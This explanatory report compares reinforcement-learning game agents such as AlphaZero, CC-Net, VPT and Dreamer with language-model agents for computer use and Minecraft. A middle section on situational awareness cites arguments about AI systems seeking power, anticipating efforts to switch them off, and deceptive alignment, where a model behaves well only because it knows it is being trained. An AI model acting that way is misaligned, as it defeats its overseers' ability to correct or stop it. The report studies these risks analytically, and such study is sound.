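# From Game-Trained Agents to Language-Model Agents: Are Game-Playing Systems Still a Guide to Frontier AI?

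## Two ways to build an agent, and what game-players were taken to show

An artificial agent is a computer program that pursues a goal by repeatedly observing its environment and choosing an action. Examples include a chess program and a program that books flights through a web browser. For most of the 2010s, researchers built their most impressive agents with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the system acts and receives a numerical reward, and a training procedure makes rewarded behaviour more likely. They often trained each agent from scratch for a single game. Builders who want an agent for many settings now tend to start from a language model, a neural network that has already learned to predict an enormous quantity of human writing, some of it about AI.

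The change matters for an argument about AI risk as well as for engineering. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, plays chess better than any human and has no representation of itself, its training process or the people who ran that process. So great competence does not require self-knowledge, and perhaps powerful future AI systems will not have any either. That inference about future systems is uncertain, and its strength depends on how each kind of agent is built.

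### How AlphaZero learned

An RL agent receives an observation, picks an action and at some point gets a reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on the observation. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and learning means changing the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the observation, action and reward for AlphaZero. In chess, the observation is a stack of 119 8×8 grids. They record where the pieces stood in each of the last eight positions, including the current one, whether a position has repeated, whose turn it is, how many moves have been played, who may still castle and how long the game has gone without progress. The action is one of 4,672 encoded moves, with illegal moves given zero probability.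 The reward comes only at the end of the game and is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

The network, with weights $\theta$, turns a position into two outputs. One is a list of move probabilities, $\mathbf{p}$, which serves as a first guess at what to play. The other is a number, $v$, which estimates how the game will end. The weights start out random, so both outputs are worthless at first.

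AlphaZero then plays against itself. Before each move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which means that it tries out continuations in simulation (800 of them per move during training). The search favours moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to promising positions and that it has not yet visited much. The visit counts at the end give a second set of move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, which is usually better than the first guess because it rests on looking ahead. The program picks its move from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, does the same for the other side, and carries on until the rules of chess settle the result, $z$. Training then changes the weights so as to reduce

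$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\|\theta\|^2$$

The squared term is large when the network misjudged who would win. The middle term is large when the network's first guess was far from what the search settled on, and the last term discourages large weights. The adjusted network guides the search in the next games, so the search starts from better guesses and finds better moves, which the network then learns to guess.

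AlphaZero's chess training took nine hours and 44 million games, which were generated on 5,000 of Google's specialized chips. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the 2018 journal version, that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, after four hours. In a 1,000-game match, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, so its network's evaluations made up for a much smaller search.

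AlphaZero is the standard example of a tabula-rasa agent, which RL trains from random initial weights without human demonstrations or text. In Go, it also surpassed an earlier DeepMind program that had learned partly from human games. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that talk of a blank slate is overstated, and Silver and colleagues' list of the program's built-in knowledge gives him some support. AlphaZero had the exact rules, which it used to simulate positions during search. Its designers also matched the network's layout to the board, scaled random exploration to the typical number of legal moves, and capped game length based on how long games usually last. AlphaZero still fits the definition, though, because all this is knowledge about the game, and the definition excludes only human play and human writing.

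AlphaZero belongs to a broader class of specialized agents, many of which are less pure. A specialized agent is one trained for a single game, task or narrow family of tasks, with or without human data. DeepMind used the same AlphaZero algorithm for three games but trained a separate network for each, and as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

### How a language model becomes an agent

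The other route begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text, and often images and video, without being set a particular task. For text, training adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next word in a passage more probable. This produces a strong prior, meaning the knowledge and tendencies an agent has before any experience of the task. AlphaZero started with the rules and the board layout built in, but its network's weights were random.

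Predicting what a person would write next is a form of imitation, and a known weakness of agents trained by imitation is that small mistakes can lead to larger ones. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) illustrates this with Stephane Ross's work around 2009 on the racing game SuperTuxKart. Ross recorded his own driving and trained a network to press the buttons he would have pressed, a technique called behavioural cloning. The car drove well for a few seconds and then went off the edge. Ross was a decent driver, so his recordings held few examples of a car in trouble. Once the network drifted slightly off course, it was in a situation the recordings hardly covered, so it made a worse mistake and drifted further.

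Something similar seems to have happened to the first popular agents built on language models. In April 2023 two projects, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop, with one prompt to turn a goal into a to-do list and further prompts to work through the items. The lists were often sensible, but the model would make a small early error, fail to correct it and grow more confused. By the end of the year most people had given up on both projects.

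Two later stages of training address the problem, with different tools. Supervised fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on examples of the desired output, such as good answers to questions or worked sequences of actions. This is still imitation, of better-chosen material. RL from verifiable rewards is closer to AlphaZero's kind of learning. The model attempts a problem, a program checks whether it succeeded, and the check supplies the reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model in this way on mathematics and programming problems, whose answers software can mark without a human. (Developers also use RL from human feedback, in which a second model, trained on people's preferences between answers, provides the reward. According to Understanding AI, that now serves mainly to shape a model's manner.)

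RL can reinforce success only if success sometimes happens. DeepMind could use RL throughout for chess because in self-play even two very weak players are evenly matched, and one of them wins unless they draw. A network that emits random characters will practically never produce a correct proof or a working program, so the checker will have nothing to reward. Pretraining brings the model to the point where some attempts succeed. This is a reason to expect RL and pretraining to work together in language-model agents, so "RL or language models" is a poor description of the choice builders face.

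The last component, the harness, is software around the model and involves no training. A model that produces text cannot by itself click a button or retain information between sessions. The harness feeds it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. AutoGPT was an early and fairly minimal harness. A language-model agent is an agent whose decisions come from a pretrained language model, whether its builders have only prompted the model or have trained it further to act.

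### What AlphaZero does not represent

AlphaZero's inputs imply fairly directly that it lacks a self-model (an agent's representation of what it is, what it can do and how it was made). The 119 grids hold pieces, counts and castling rights. The closest they come to representing AlphaZero itself is a marker for the side to move, and nothing in them refers to a computer, a training run or an engineer. AlphaZero also never played a human opponent in training.

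The number $v$ does reflect AlphaZero's own strength in a limited sense, because it estimates how a game will end when AlphaZero plays both sides. AlphaZero's moves also affect what it becomes, because it trains on the games it plays. But training does not reward it for taking either fact into account, and doing so would not help it during a game.

AlphaZero does, however, have a rich representation of chess, including some knowledge that was new to the best human players. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) searched its internal activity for chess concepts and found some that do not appear in human games. Four leading grandmasters studied positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four improved on their earlier performance with them. Because the search was for chess concepts, it would have missed most other things, so the case that AlphaZero lacks a self-model still rests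 on its inputs.

What is missing is called situational awareness. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) breaks it down into knowing what one is, recognizing one's current circumstances and acting rationally on both. Knowing facts about oneself is not enough, as *Taken out of context* (2023) illustrates with a man who knows various things about Brad Pitt but not that he is Brad Pitt. A model might likewise have accurate information about how companies train and test models of its kind, but not use it because it does not know that it is one of them. The paper calls knowledge of this last kind self-locating knowledge.

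Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses a related idea. He examines the danger that AI systems might gain power over people in ways nobody intended, and he focuses on systems with three properties. They have advanced capabilities, meaning that they outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power today, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. They engage in agentic planning, meaning that they make and execute plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. They also have strategic awareness, meaning that those models are "broad, informed, and sophisticated enough to represent with reasonable accuracy" the effects of gaining and keeping different forms of power over people and their surroundings. As a rough test, such a system could predict about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power or tried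 to stop humans from switching it off, and it would use that understanding in its planning.

Arbital's *Big-picture strategic awareness* describes a related concept, which Carlsmith credits to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. An agent with this awareness must understand that it is an AI, that it runs on a computer, that it is surrounded by programmers whose behaviour it can model, and that the world beyond its task can matter to its goals. AlphaZero understands none of this. Carlsmith still counts AlphaZero and its predecessor AlphaGo as agentic planners, and says that AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the Go board. The same reasoning applies to AlphaZero. The two systems therefore show that an agent can plan without strategic awareness.

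### Three claims that are easy to run together

People can mean quite different things when they cite AlphaZero in this connection, and the evidence for them is of different kinds.

The modest version is that a system can be superhuman at a hard task, and plan well, without any situational or strategic awareness. AlphaZero shows this, and no later system can change that. It is also a useful corrective to arguments of the form "humans do this task using that ability, so an AI will need the ability too", which Carlsmith himself warns have a poor track record.

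AlphaZero does not show how far the existence claim extends. Chess is not among the tasks that Carlsmith counts as advanced capabilities, so AlphaZero has only one of his three properties. More importantly, facts about the player do not affect which chess moves are good. But for an agent that runs a business, or works for days on a computer it shares with other people, the best plan depends on what the agent can do, who will check its work and what happens if its session ends. Carlsmith thinks many of the tasks people want done are like this, and that systems without strategic awareness would be much less useful for them. AlphaZero is not evidence for or against this view, because nobody gave it such a task.

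The claim about method is that developers will build frontier systems (the most capable ones of their day) the way DeepMind built AlphaZero, by RL from a blank start in simulated worlds. This was a reasonable view in 2018, when Silver and colleagues presented their result as a step towards a program that could learn to master any game. In 2021, Carlsmith still described one plausible route in which developers would train planners with a broad picture of the world, for example in RL environments with many agents, and then fine-tune them for particular jobs. We can test the claim only by looking at how developers build their systems, because results in chess don't show that.

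Another version of the claim is a forecast that frontier systems will lack self-knowledge, as AlphaZero does. This version matters for assessing AI risk. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats situational awareness as a plausible precondition for an AI system to seek power successfully against its developers' wishes, and especially for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training because it understands that it is being trained. If the forecast held, these risks would look less pressing.

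The forecast depends on the claim about method, but either could be wrong while the other is right. If developers had kept using RL from a blank start, but in environments full of computers and people instead of board games, an agent might well have learned a working model of its own situation, because such a model would have been useful there. Carlsmith observed in 2021 that training models on large bodies of internet text seems "ill-suited to limiting their understanding of their strategic situation", and a model trained on text about AI, training and oversight starts with information that AlphaZero never had. But the model may not apply any of this to itself (*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* describes early tests as inconclusive), or use it when planning, which Carlsmith also requires.

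### What would count as displacement

The recent history of agents bears most directly on the claim about method. The best evidence comes from tasks that people first attempted with a specialized agent and later with a language model, when the later builders could have used either. The evidence is stronger if the same group built both, because that group knew the older method well and still abandoned it. A language-model agent that succeeds at a task no game-player ever attempted is much weaker evidence, because there was no earlier agent for it to replace.

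Builders may choose a language model over a specialized agent because it follows instructions in English, or because one model can play fifty games, even if the specialized agent is stronger at each game. The agent they replace may also not have been trained by AlphaZero's method. Many specialized agents learned by copying human play, and a language model's win over one of those is not evidence of how it compares with agents that learned from scratch.

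Mixed cases will be common, because RL works far better on a model that sometimes succeeds. An agent that gets its basic competence from pretraining and its reliability from RL is a language-model agent by the definition above, but its training may still include most of AlphaZero's loop of trying, scoring and adjusting. Such an agent would partly support the claim about method, since it would keep the reward-driven training but not the blank start. It would count more heavily against the forecast, because AlphaZero's ignorance came from the blank start and the closed board, and hardly at all from the use of rewards.

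## Using a computer: from World of Bits and Universe to computer-use models

Operating a computer is probably the clearest case in which developers tried RL first and language models later on much the same tasks. A user asks in ordinary English for a result, such as a flight booking, and the agent has to produce it with a mouse and keyboard. OpenAI tried this in 2016 and 2017 with Universe and World of Bits, and returned to it years later with an agent built on a language model.

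### Turning the web into a game

Universe let an agent see a screen and use a keyboard and mouse, so that researchers could use ordinary software for RL as they already used Atari games. World of Bits applied the idea to web pages. It introduced a set of small practice tasks called MiniWoB, which others extended in 2018 into a widely used test, MiniWoB++. In each task, the agent gets a short instruction to press a certain button or fill in a form, and a program scores the result.

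The trouble was sparse reward, meaning the agent gets no useful signal until it finishes the whole task. An untrained agent moves the cursor at random and presses arbitrary keys. If one random action in a hundred is right and a form takes five right actions in a row, the agent will complete the form about once in ten billion attempts. Until then, every attempt gets the same failing score, so training has nothing to reinforce. AlphaZero avoided this problem by playing against itself, an equally weak opponent it could sometimes beat, but filling in a web form involves no opponent.

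The World of Bits team tried imitation as a remedy. *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers* (Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team recorded 17 hours of people doing the tasks, but that networks trained only to imitate the recordings solved just 5% more tasks than random behaviour did. Agents that combined imitation with RL had perfect scores on some one-click tasks but scored zero at logging in, copying and pasting, and booking a flight.

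Later researchers made success more common by simplifying the problem. They let agents act directly on the elements of a page instead of finding them with a cursor, restricted the available actions, or trained agents on gradually harder tasks. With such help, one RL agent from 2018 booked flights perfectly. Agents could therefore learn despite sparse reward, but this took human design work, much of which would not have carried over to ordinary software.

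### CC-Net: 6,300 hours of demonstrations

DeepMind took up the problem in 2022 with an agent called CC-Net. Humphreys and colleagues kept the World of Bits combination of copying and RL but concluded that it had mainly lacked data. They paid 77 people to do the 104 MiniWoB++ tasks and collected 2.4 million demonstrations, or about 6,300 hours, nearly 400 times the original amount.

CC-Net receives the instruction, a small image of the screen and the page's Document Object Model (DOM), a structured list of the page's elements and their text. It has a vocabulary of 370 words, and a formula assigns any other word to one of 1,000 spare slots. It had to learn what these words meant from the tasks alone. At each step it picks one of ten types of action, such as a click or a key press, and, if needed, a cursor position on a 51-by-51 grid. When it has to enter text, it can usually choose a string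 that the test supplies instead of composing one.

Training combined behavioural cloning of the demonstrations with RL on the agent's own attempts, and weighted the two objectives equally from the start. The agent's mean score across the suite matched that of the human participants.

Neither objective alone came close to this. The scores below show the pattern on six tasks. The RL-only scores are approximate because *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks* (Kim, Baldi and McAleer, 2023) estimated them from CC-Net's published graphs.

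| Task | RL alone | Cloning alone | Both | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click the centre of a circle | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Choose a date (easy version) | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Choose a date (medium version) | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Choose a date (full version) | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Reply to an email | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Book a flight | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

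In the three date-picking rows, RL alone is nearly perfect on the easy version and collapses on the medium one, as one would expect if random exploration finds the reward in the first case and almost never in the second. Cloning declines more gently but is unreliable on all three. The mixture most likely works because copying people leads the agent to succeed occasionally, and RL then makes those successes routine. But when Humphreys and colleagues used only a thousandth of their data, about six hours, the network memorized the demonstrations and did no better than with RL alone.

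CC-Net's human-level average does not show that it could handle new kinds of task, because it was tested on the same 104 kinds it had practised, though with varying details. Its performance also fell by 75% without access to the DOM. Humphreys and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per condition, so the smaller differences between conditions are uncertain. CC-Net scored zero on two tasks. One was a memory game that flashed its buttons faster than the agent looked at the screen. The other required it to find and delete a file by typing Unix commands, and the researchers could not explain that failure.

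By this report's definitions, CC-Net is a specialized agent that used human data. Only the variant trained purely by RL started from scratch, as AlphaZero did. That variant failed on most tasks that needed several steps, even though it came five years after World of Bits and used a much more modern network.

### A language model with two or three examples

Kim, Baldi and McAleer attempted MiniWoB++ without any training or reward. They prompted GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 on some tasks, with two or three worked examples of each task. CC-Net was trained on an average of about 23,000 demonstrations per task, roughly 11,000 times as many.

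Their method has the model correct its own output. The model writes a plan for the task, and is then prompted to find problems with the plan and write a better one. For each step of the plan, the model proposes an action, then revises it using the page's current HTML. For example, if the plan calls for clicking "the email from Bob", the revision identifies which element on the page that is. If the resulting command is in a format the harness cannot execute, the model rewrites it.

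On 55 tasks, the prompted model beat the best published results from RL alone by 27 percentage points on average, and those from imitation alone by 37. Kim and colleagues claim the best performance to date in their abstract, but the full CC-Net scored higher. The prompted model beat only a version of CC-Net without the list of ready-made strings, by 6%. They consider this the fairer comparison because their model had to write its own text. That is reasonable, though other differences favoured the prompted model. It did not attempt tasks that required dragging, and the researchers left out some tasks whose HTML was too long for it and shortened the email and social media pages in others.

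The file-deletion task best illustrates the value of the language model's prior knowledge. The prompted model completed it every time, while CC-Net never did, despite training on thousands of demonstrations. Most human participants had never used a Unix terminal and needed training before they did well. The language model was pretrained on internet text, which contains many Unix commands, and it presumably used that knowledge here.

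The prompted model did much worse than CC-Net at guessing a number from 0 to 9 with feedback, scoring 0.20 against 1.00. It made a workable plan to try every digit in turn, but strayed from it over more than fifty steps. It also played tic-tac-toe worse than CC-Net (0.56 against 0.83), sometimes failing to block an opponent who was about to win. Practice helps much more with these tasks than knowing facts about computers.

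Not every pretrained language model was good enough. The original GPT-3, which OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions, struggled with the same prompts, although Kim and colleagues thought more careful prompting might have helped. An earlier language model that Google researchers had fine-tuned on 12,000 demonstrations also did much worse than the prompted model. Knowledge learned from text was clearly useful by 2023, but to use it well, an agent needed a capable model and a way to connect that knowledge to the page.

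### The argument from priors

The AI researcher Shunyu Yao generalizes from this history in *The Second Half* (2025). He divides RL into the learning algorithm, the environment and the priors the agent starts with. For decades, he argues, researchers focused almost entirely on the algorithm. OpenAI then saw that environments mattered too, and planned to turn the whole digital world into an RL environment and solve it with a good algorithm. The plan produced agents that could play the video game Dota and control a robotic hand, but it never came close to solving web navigation, and agents trained in one domain did not work in another. Yao concludes that the agents lacked the necessary priors, which language pretraining, a method unrelated to RL, later supplied.

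Andrej Karpathy, who worked on the web-using agent within Universe and co-wrote the World of Bits paper, makes a similar judgement. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), he calls the field's focus on games a misstep and says of his own project that it was "so early that we shouldn't have been working on that". In his view, an agent that mashes keys in search of a reward uses enormous amounts of computing power and learns nothing, because its network does not yet represent anything useful. Today's computer-using agents succeed because they start from a language model.

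Yao adds that language pretraining gave models good priors for conversation but weaker ones for controlling computers or playing video games, which are further from what people write about online. He had seen this with CALM, an agent he built on GPT-2 to play text adventure games. Even with pretraining, CALM needed millions of RL steps to improve at a single game, and what it learned did not transfer to new games.

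Yao believes that letting the agent reason in words before it acts changed this. A language model has learned from human writing which thoughts tend to be useful in which situations, such as that a dangerous dungeon calls for a weapon and that weapons may be in locked chests. Reasoning lets the agent apply this knowledge to a game it has never played. In classical RL theory, reasoning looks like a terrible idea because a thought earns no reward and leaves the world unchanged, so adding thoughts to the agent's options is like adding empty boxes to a lottery. If one of two boxes holds a million dollars, a random choice is worth $500,000 on average, but adding infinitely many empty boxes reduces that value to nothing. This argument assumes that the agent chooses at random, whereas a language model uses what it has learned to choose its thoughts. Yao admits he cannot fully explain why reasoning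 works so well.

Both men are judging with hindsight, and both worked at the company whose change of direction they describe. No one has repeated Universe with the computing power of 2026, so its failure does not prove that RL from scratch could never learn to use a computer. However, CC-Net also supports the view that such an agent needs a prior. Humphreys and colleagues described their demonstrations as a source of "behavioural priors", and their agent needed them. In 2022 the disagreement was about where a prior should come from, and DeepMind paid people to record thousands of hours of demonstrations. A language model's text prior is much broader, and developers can reuse it for tasks that nobody has demonstrated.

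### How developers train a computer-use model

Current computer-use models combine all of these ingredients. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance, gives an unusually detailed account of how one was trained. UI-TARS-2 starts from Seed1.6, a pretrained language model with a component for reading images. It receives screenshots, writes out its reasoning and then clicks, presses a key or, when permitted, runs a terminal command. ByteDance trained the model in three stages and repeated them.

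The first stage continues pretraining with material about using software, including tutorials and instructional videos. These usually show what to click but not why, so ByteDance installed recording software on paid annotators' own computers and asked them to think aloud as they worked. Some were experts, and others were novices asked to figure out unfamiliar tasks. The transcripts give the model examples of reasoning together with the actions that followed.

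The second stage is supervised fine-tuning, set up to guard against the problem that sent Ross's racing car off the track. ByteDance had the model attempt each task and propose its next action, which a person could accept or replace. This taught the model how to continue from situations its own mistakes had created.

The third is RL over many turns, in which the model works through a whole task and then receives a reward. The tasks include finding obscure facts by browsing, operating 690 different websites and playing small browser games. In the games, a program sets the reward from the score. In browsing, another language model compares the agent's answer with the correct one. General website tasks often have no correct answer to compare against, so UI-TARS-2 itself judges whether an attempt succeeded from a text record and the last five screenshots. Only the games fit the strict definition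 of RL from verifiable rewards. ByteDance checked UI-TARS-2's judgements against 300 human-labelled attempts and found that it still counted too many failures as successes. Training worked anyway, perhaps because a failed attempt contains many correct steps worth reinforcing.

The update rule is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard RL algorithm from before the era of language-model agents. It adjusts the weights $\theta$ to increase

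$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(r_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\, 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

$r_t$ is the probability that the adjusted model gives to a piece of its output, divided by the probability it gave before the adjustment. The advantage, $\hat{A}_t$, measures how much better the result was than a second network, the value model, had predicted. Training makes output more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The clipping removes any incentive to change a probability by more than a set proportion in one update, which keeps a few lucky attempts from distorting the model. ByteDance set the upper limit relatively high so that the probability of rare but successful actions could rise quickly.

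The value model serves the same purpose as AlphaZero's $v$. In early experiments, its predictions often ran opposite to the rewards the agent went on to receive, so ByteDance trained it separately before RL began. ByteDance also found that PPO clearly outperformed GRPO, a popular alternative for training models to reason. At least for tasks with many steps, these results are evidence against Yao's suggestion that the RL algorithm "might be the most trivial part" given the right priors and environment.

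RL raised the score of ByteDance's model from 43.0% to 47.5% on OSWorld, a test of desktop tasks, and from 64.6% to 73.3% on AndroidWorld, a test of phone tasks. The OSWorld gain understates how much RL contributed relative to pretraining and imitation, because ByteDance added successful attempts by each RL-trained model to the fine-tuning data for the next round. The starting score of 43.0% therefore already included the benefits of earlier RL. The RL tasks took place mostly in web browsers, yet the model also improved on desktops and phones. Yao had found this kind of transfer between domains lacking in the earlier RL agents.

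RL had a larger effect in the browser games, raising the average score across 15 games from 44% to 60% of the human level. The model went from never solving a puzzle called Free-the-key to solving some of it. In a few other games progress stalled, and ByteDance suspects that the pretrained model's reasoning ability was the limit. If that is right, the prior determines how much an agent can improve through RL as well as whether it can start learning. Another finding fits less well with Yao's emphasis on reasoning. As RL progressed on website tasks, the model wrote less reasoning before each action, presumably because it had learned what to do. In the games, its reasoning grew longer when a harder level began and became shorter again as the model mastered the level.

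Developers of computer-use agents still use reinforcement learning, though they have largely stopped training from scratch. Like AlphaZero, UI-TARS-2 learns from rewards, but it starts with a model that can already read instructions and recognize a search box.

### What the scores measure

OSWorld is the usual benchmark for these systems. Its 369 tasks run in real operating systems, and a script checks the final state of the computer, for example whether a file has the right contents. When the benchmark appeared in 2024, the best model completed 12.24% of the tasks and people completed 72.36%. ByteDance's first UI-TARS model reached 24.6%, and UI-TARS-2 reached 47.5%. For comparison, ByteDance lists two other systems from 2025, an OpenAI agent at 42.9% and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet at 43.9%.

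An agent's score on a computer-use benchmark depends on the model, its harness and the test conditions. UI-TARS-2's OSWorld score rises steadily with the number of steps it may take, so scores from agents with different step limits are not directly comparable. Access to tools can matter even more. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, UI-TARS-2 scored 7.0% when it could use only the screen and 29.6% when it could also use terminal commands and other tools. A high score on a computer-use benchmark may therefore come partly from an agent's skill at avoiding the graphical interface. That is fine if the aim is to get the work done, but it makes the score weaker evidence that the agent can operate software as a person would.

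OSWorld 2.0 tests much longer work, with 108 workflows that take a person a median of 1.6 hours. At launch, the best agent fully completed 20.6% of them. OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model from September 2026, but that score includes partial credit for unfinished workflows, so it is not directly comparable with the 20.6%.

Agents with the same partial-credit score can differ greatly in how often they complete a whole workflow. If each workflow had ten equally weighted checks and an agent passed each one with an independent probability of 72.6%, it would earn 72.6% in partial credit but fully complete only about 4% of the workflows. An agent with the same partial credit that passed either every check in a workflow or none would fully complete 72.6% of them. Partial credit is more useful for work such as a report, which a person can finish from a half-written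 draft. Full completion is more useful for work such as an expense claim, where one wrong account number may make the claim worse than none.

Yao also objects more broadly to how researchers evaluate agents. In a typical benchmark, the agent works on each task without human input until it finishes, and every task is scored separately. People who delegate real work expect to be asked questions along the way, and they expect the worker to improve with experience. Yao points out that a software engineer at Google fixes problems faster as she learns the company's code, whereas an agent that fixes many problems in the same code gains no such familiarity. Tests that start the agent afresh each time give developers little reason to build that ability, and an agent taking them has no use for a record of what it has tried before or where it tends to fail.

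## Minecraft: Voyager beside agents trained from pixels

Minecraft is a video game set in a world of blocks, which players break, collect and turn into tools and buildings. The game generates a new world for each session and sets no goal, so AI researchers chose the goal of starting with nothing and obtaining a diamond or a diamond tool. They have tried this with agents that learned by RL from scratch, agents that first copied human players, and GPT-4 writing programs. That makes Minecraft a natural second case after computer use, although the agents played under such different conditions that their results are hard to compare.

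### Why luck is not enough

A player first chops a tree for logs, turns the logs into planks, and uses the planks to make sticks and a crafting table. With these, the player makes a wooden pickaxe, which can mine stone. A stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, a furnace turns the ore into ingots, and the ingots go into an iron pickaxe, which can mine diamonds. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to get that far, or 24,000 actions at 20 actions a second.

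An untrained agent gets stuck long before the recipe matters. A player already facing a tree must hold down the attack button for 60 consecutive steps to gather one log. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) put the chance of doing this through random play at $(1/2)^{60}$, or about one in a billion billion. An agent that chose at random 20 times a second, with even odds, whether to press the button would take about 3.7 billion years on average to hold it for 60 steps in a row.

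Suppose instead that the agent can carry out any sensible task it chooses, such as chopping a tree or smelting ore. A common breakdown of the route to a diamond has 12 items. If the agent chooses blindly among ten tasks for each item, only one of which is right, it will choose the whole chain correctly once in $10^{12}$ attempts. An agent that has read the recipes and chooses correctly 95% of the time will get the chain right in $0.95^{12}$, or 54%, of attempts. If it also fails at one in ten of the tasks it carries out, it will reach the diamond about 15% of the time.

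Rewarding the agent for each new item also helps, because it can learn to get one item before it looks for the next. It then needs about ten tries per stage, or 120 in all, instead of a trillion. This generously assumes that it learns a stage from one success.

These figures for choosing tasks are invented, but they illustrate two things an agent can lack, knowledge of what to do next and the control to do it. Text about Minecraft helps a great deal with knowledge but hardly at all with control, because people rarely describe their mouse movements in writing.

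### VPT: copying video, then RL

The internet has a huge amount of Minecraft gameplay video, but the videos do not record which keys the players pressed. For OpenAI's Video PreTraining (VPT), Baker and colleagues paid contractors to play while software logged their keyboard and mouse input, then trained a network to infer each action from the frames before and after it. This is much easier than predicting a player's next action, because the effect of the action is already visible. After training on 1,962 hours of recordings, the network identified 90.6% of key presses correctly, and OpenAI used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video. Later experiments suggested that as few as 100 hours of recordings might have been enough. CC-Net needed 6,300 hours because it learned to act directly from its demonstrations.

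OpenAI then used behavioural cloning to train an agent on the labelled video. The agent saw only the screen and used the ordinary mouse and keyboard controls, including dragging items in menus. It learned to chop trees, swim and hunt animals. It made a crafting table about once every five hours, whereas the contractors made more than five an hour.

RL came last, with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. Baker and colleagues started it from three different points, which makes this one of the clearest experiments on what a prior is worth:

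- From random weights, the agent earned almost nothing and never learned to gather logs reliably.
- From the cloned agent, RL got as far as mining iron ore and making furnaces, but the agent never learned to smelt the ore.
- From a cloned agent with extra training on videos of the first minutes of a game, RL produced an agent that made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of ten-minute games, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%.

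Human players with the same goal and time limit managed these in 57%, 15% and 12% of games. The best agent was about as good as people at finding diamonds but clearly worse at the last step. Its RL stage took about 1.3 million games, or more than 20 years of play.

The agent could also easily lose this prior during RL, so OpenAI penalized it for moving too far from its cloned behaviour. Without the penalty, progress stalled at logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. While practising chopping wood, the agent probably forgot skills copied from video that would have been useful only later.

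### DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4: practice in an imagined game

DeepMind's DreamerV3 learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without any human recordings. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature* in 2025) describes how the agent learns a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will see and what reward it will get if it takes a given action. A second network chooses actions and a third estimates future reward, and both train on sequences of about 15 steps that the world model generates. Unlike AlphaZero, DreamerV3 had to learn the rules of its game. It uses the world model only for training, and in an actual game it picks each action without looking ahead.

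Hafner and colleagues trained ten of these agents for 100 million steps each, which took about nine days per agent on one graphics processor. All ten found at least one diamond during training, while none of the agents trained with three older RL algorithms did. Even by the end of training, however, DreamerV3 obtained diamonds in only 0.4% of its half-hour games.

Differences in the controls explain much of the gap between this result and VPT's, in which RL from scratch could barely gather wood. DreamerV3 could craft an item with a single action instead of dragging ingredients around a menu, and Hafner and colleagues used a block-breaking setting that spared the agent from holding down the attack button for long. The agent also received its inventory, health and hunger as numbers alongside a small image. With these controls, even some older algorithms got as far as the iron pickaxe, which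 suggests that RL from scratch failed in OpenAI's experiment more because of the native mouse and keyboard than because of the length of the recipe.

DreamerV3 still counts as a tabula-rasa agent, since it used no human play and no text. But its designers rewarded it the first time it obtained each of 12 items that lead to a diamond, and that choice of items gave it much of the knowledge needed to get one.

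Dreamer 4 returned to the native controls and to human data. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) used 2,541 hours of gameplay recorded by OpenAI's contractors, and their agent did not interact with the game while it was learning. They first trained a world model to predict the video, then trained the agent to copy the players' actions, and finally ran RL entirely inside the world model. They had robots in mind, since letting a partly trained agent practice in the real world can be unsafe. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview with later additions, compares this sequence of pretraining followed by RL to the training of language models.

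Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long games and obtained diamonds in 0.7%. For comparison, Hafner and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma 3, Google's pretrained vision and language model, on the same recordings to output key presses and mouse movements. A model trained to act this way is called a vision-language-action model. The Gemma agent made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games.

The same group trained a specialized agent, Dreamer 4, and an agent based on Gemma from the same demonstrations, and Dreamer 4 performed better. Part of the gap comes from RL, which the Gemma agent did not get. But behavioral cloning also worked better starting from Dreamer 4's world model than from Gemma, even though Gemma's pretraining used far more data and computing power. Gemma's pretraining still helped, since the same cloning from random weights did worse.

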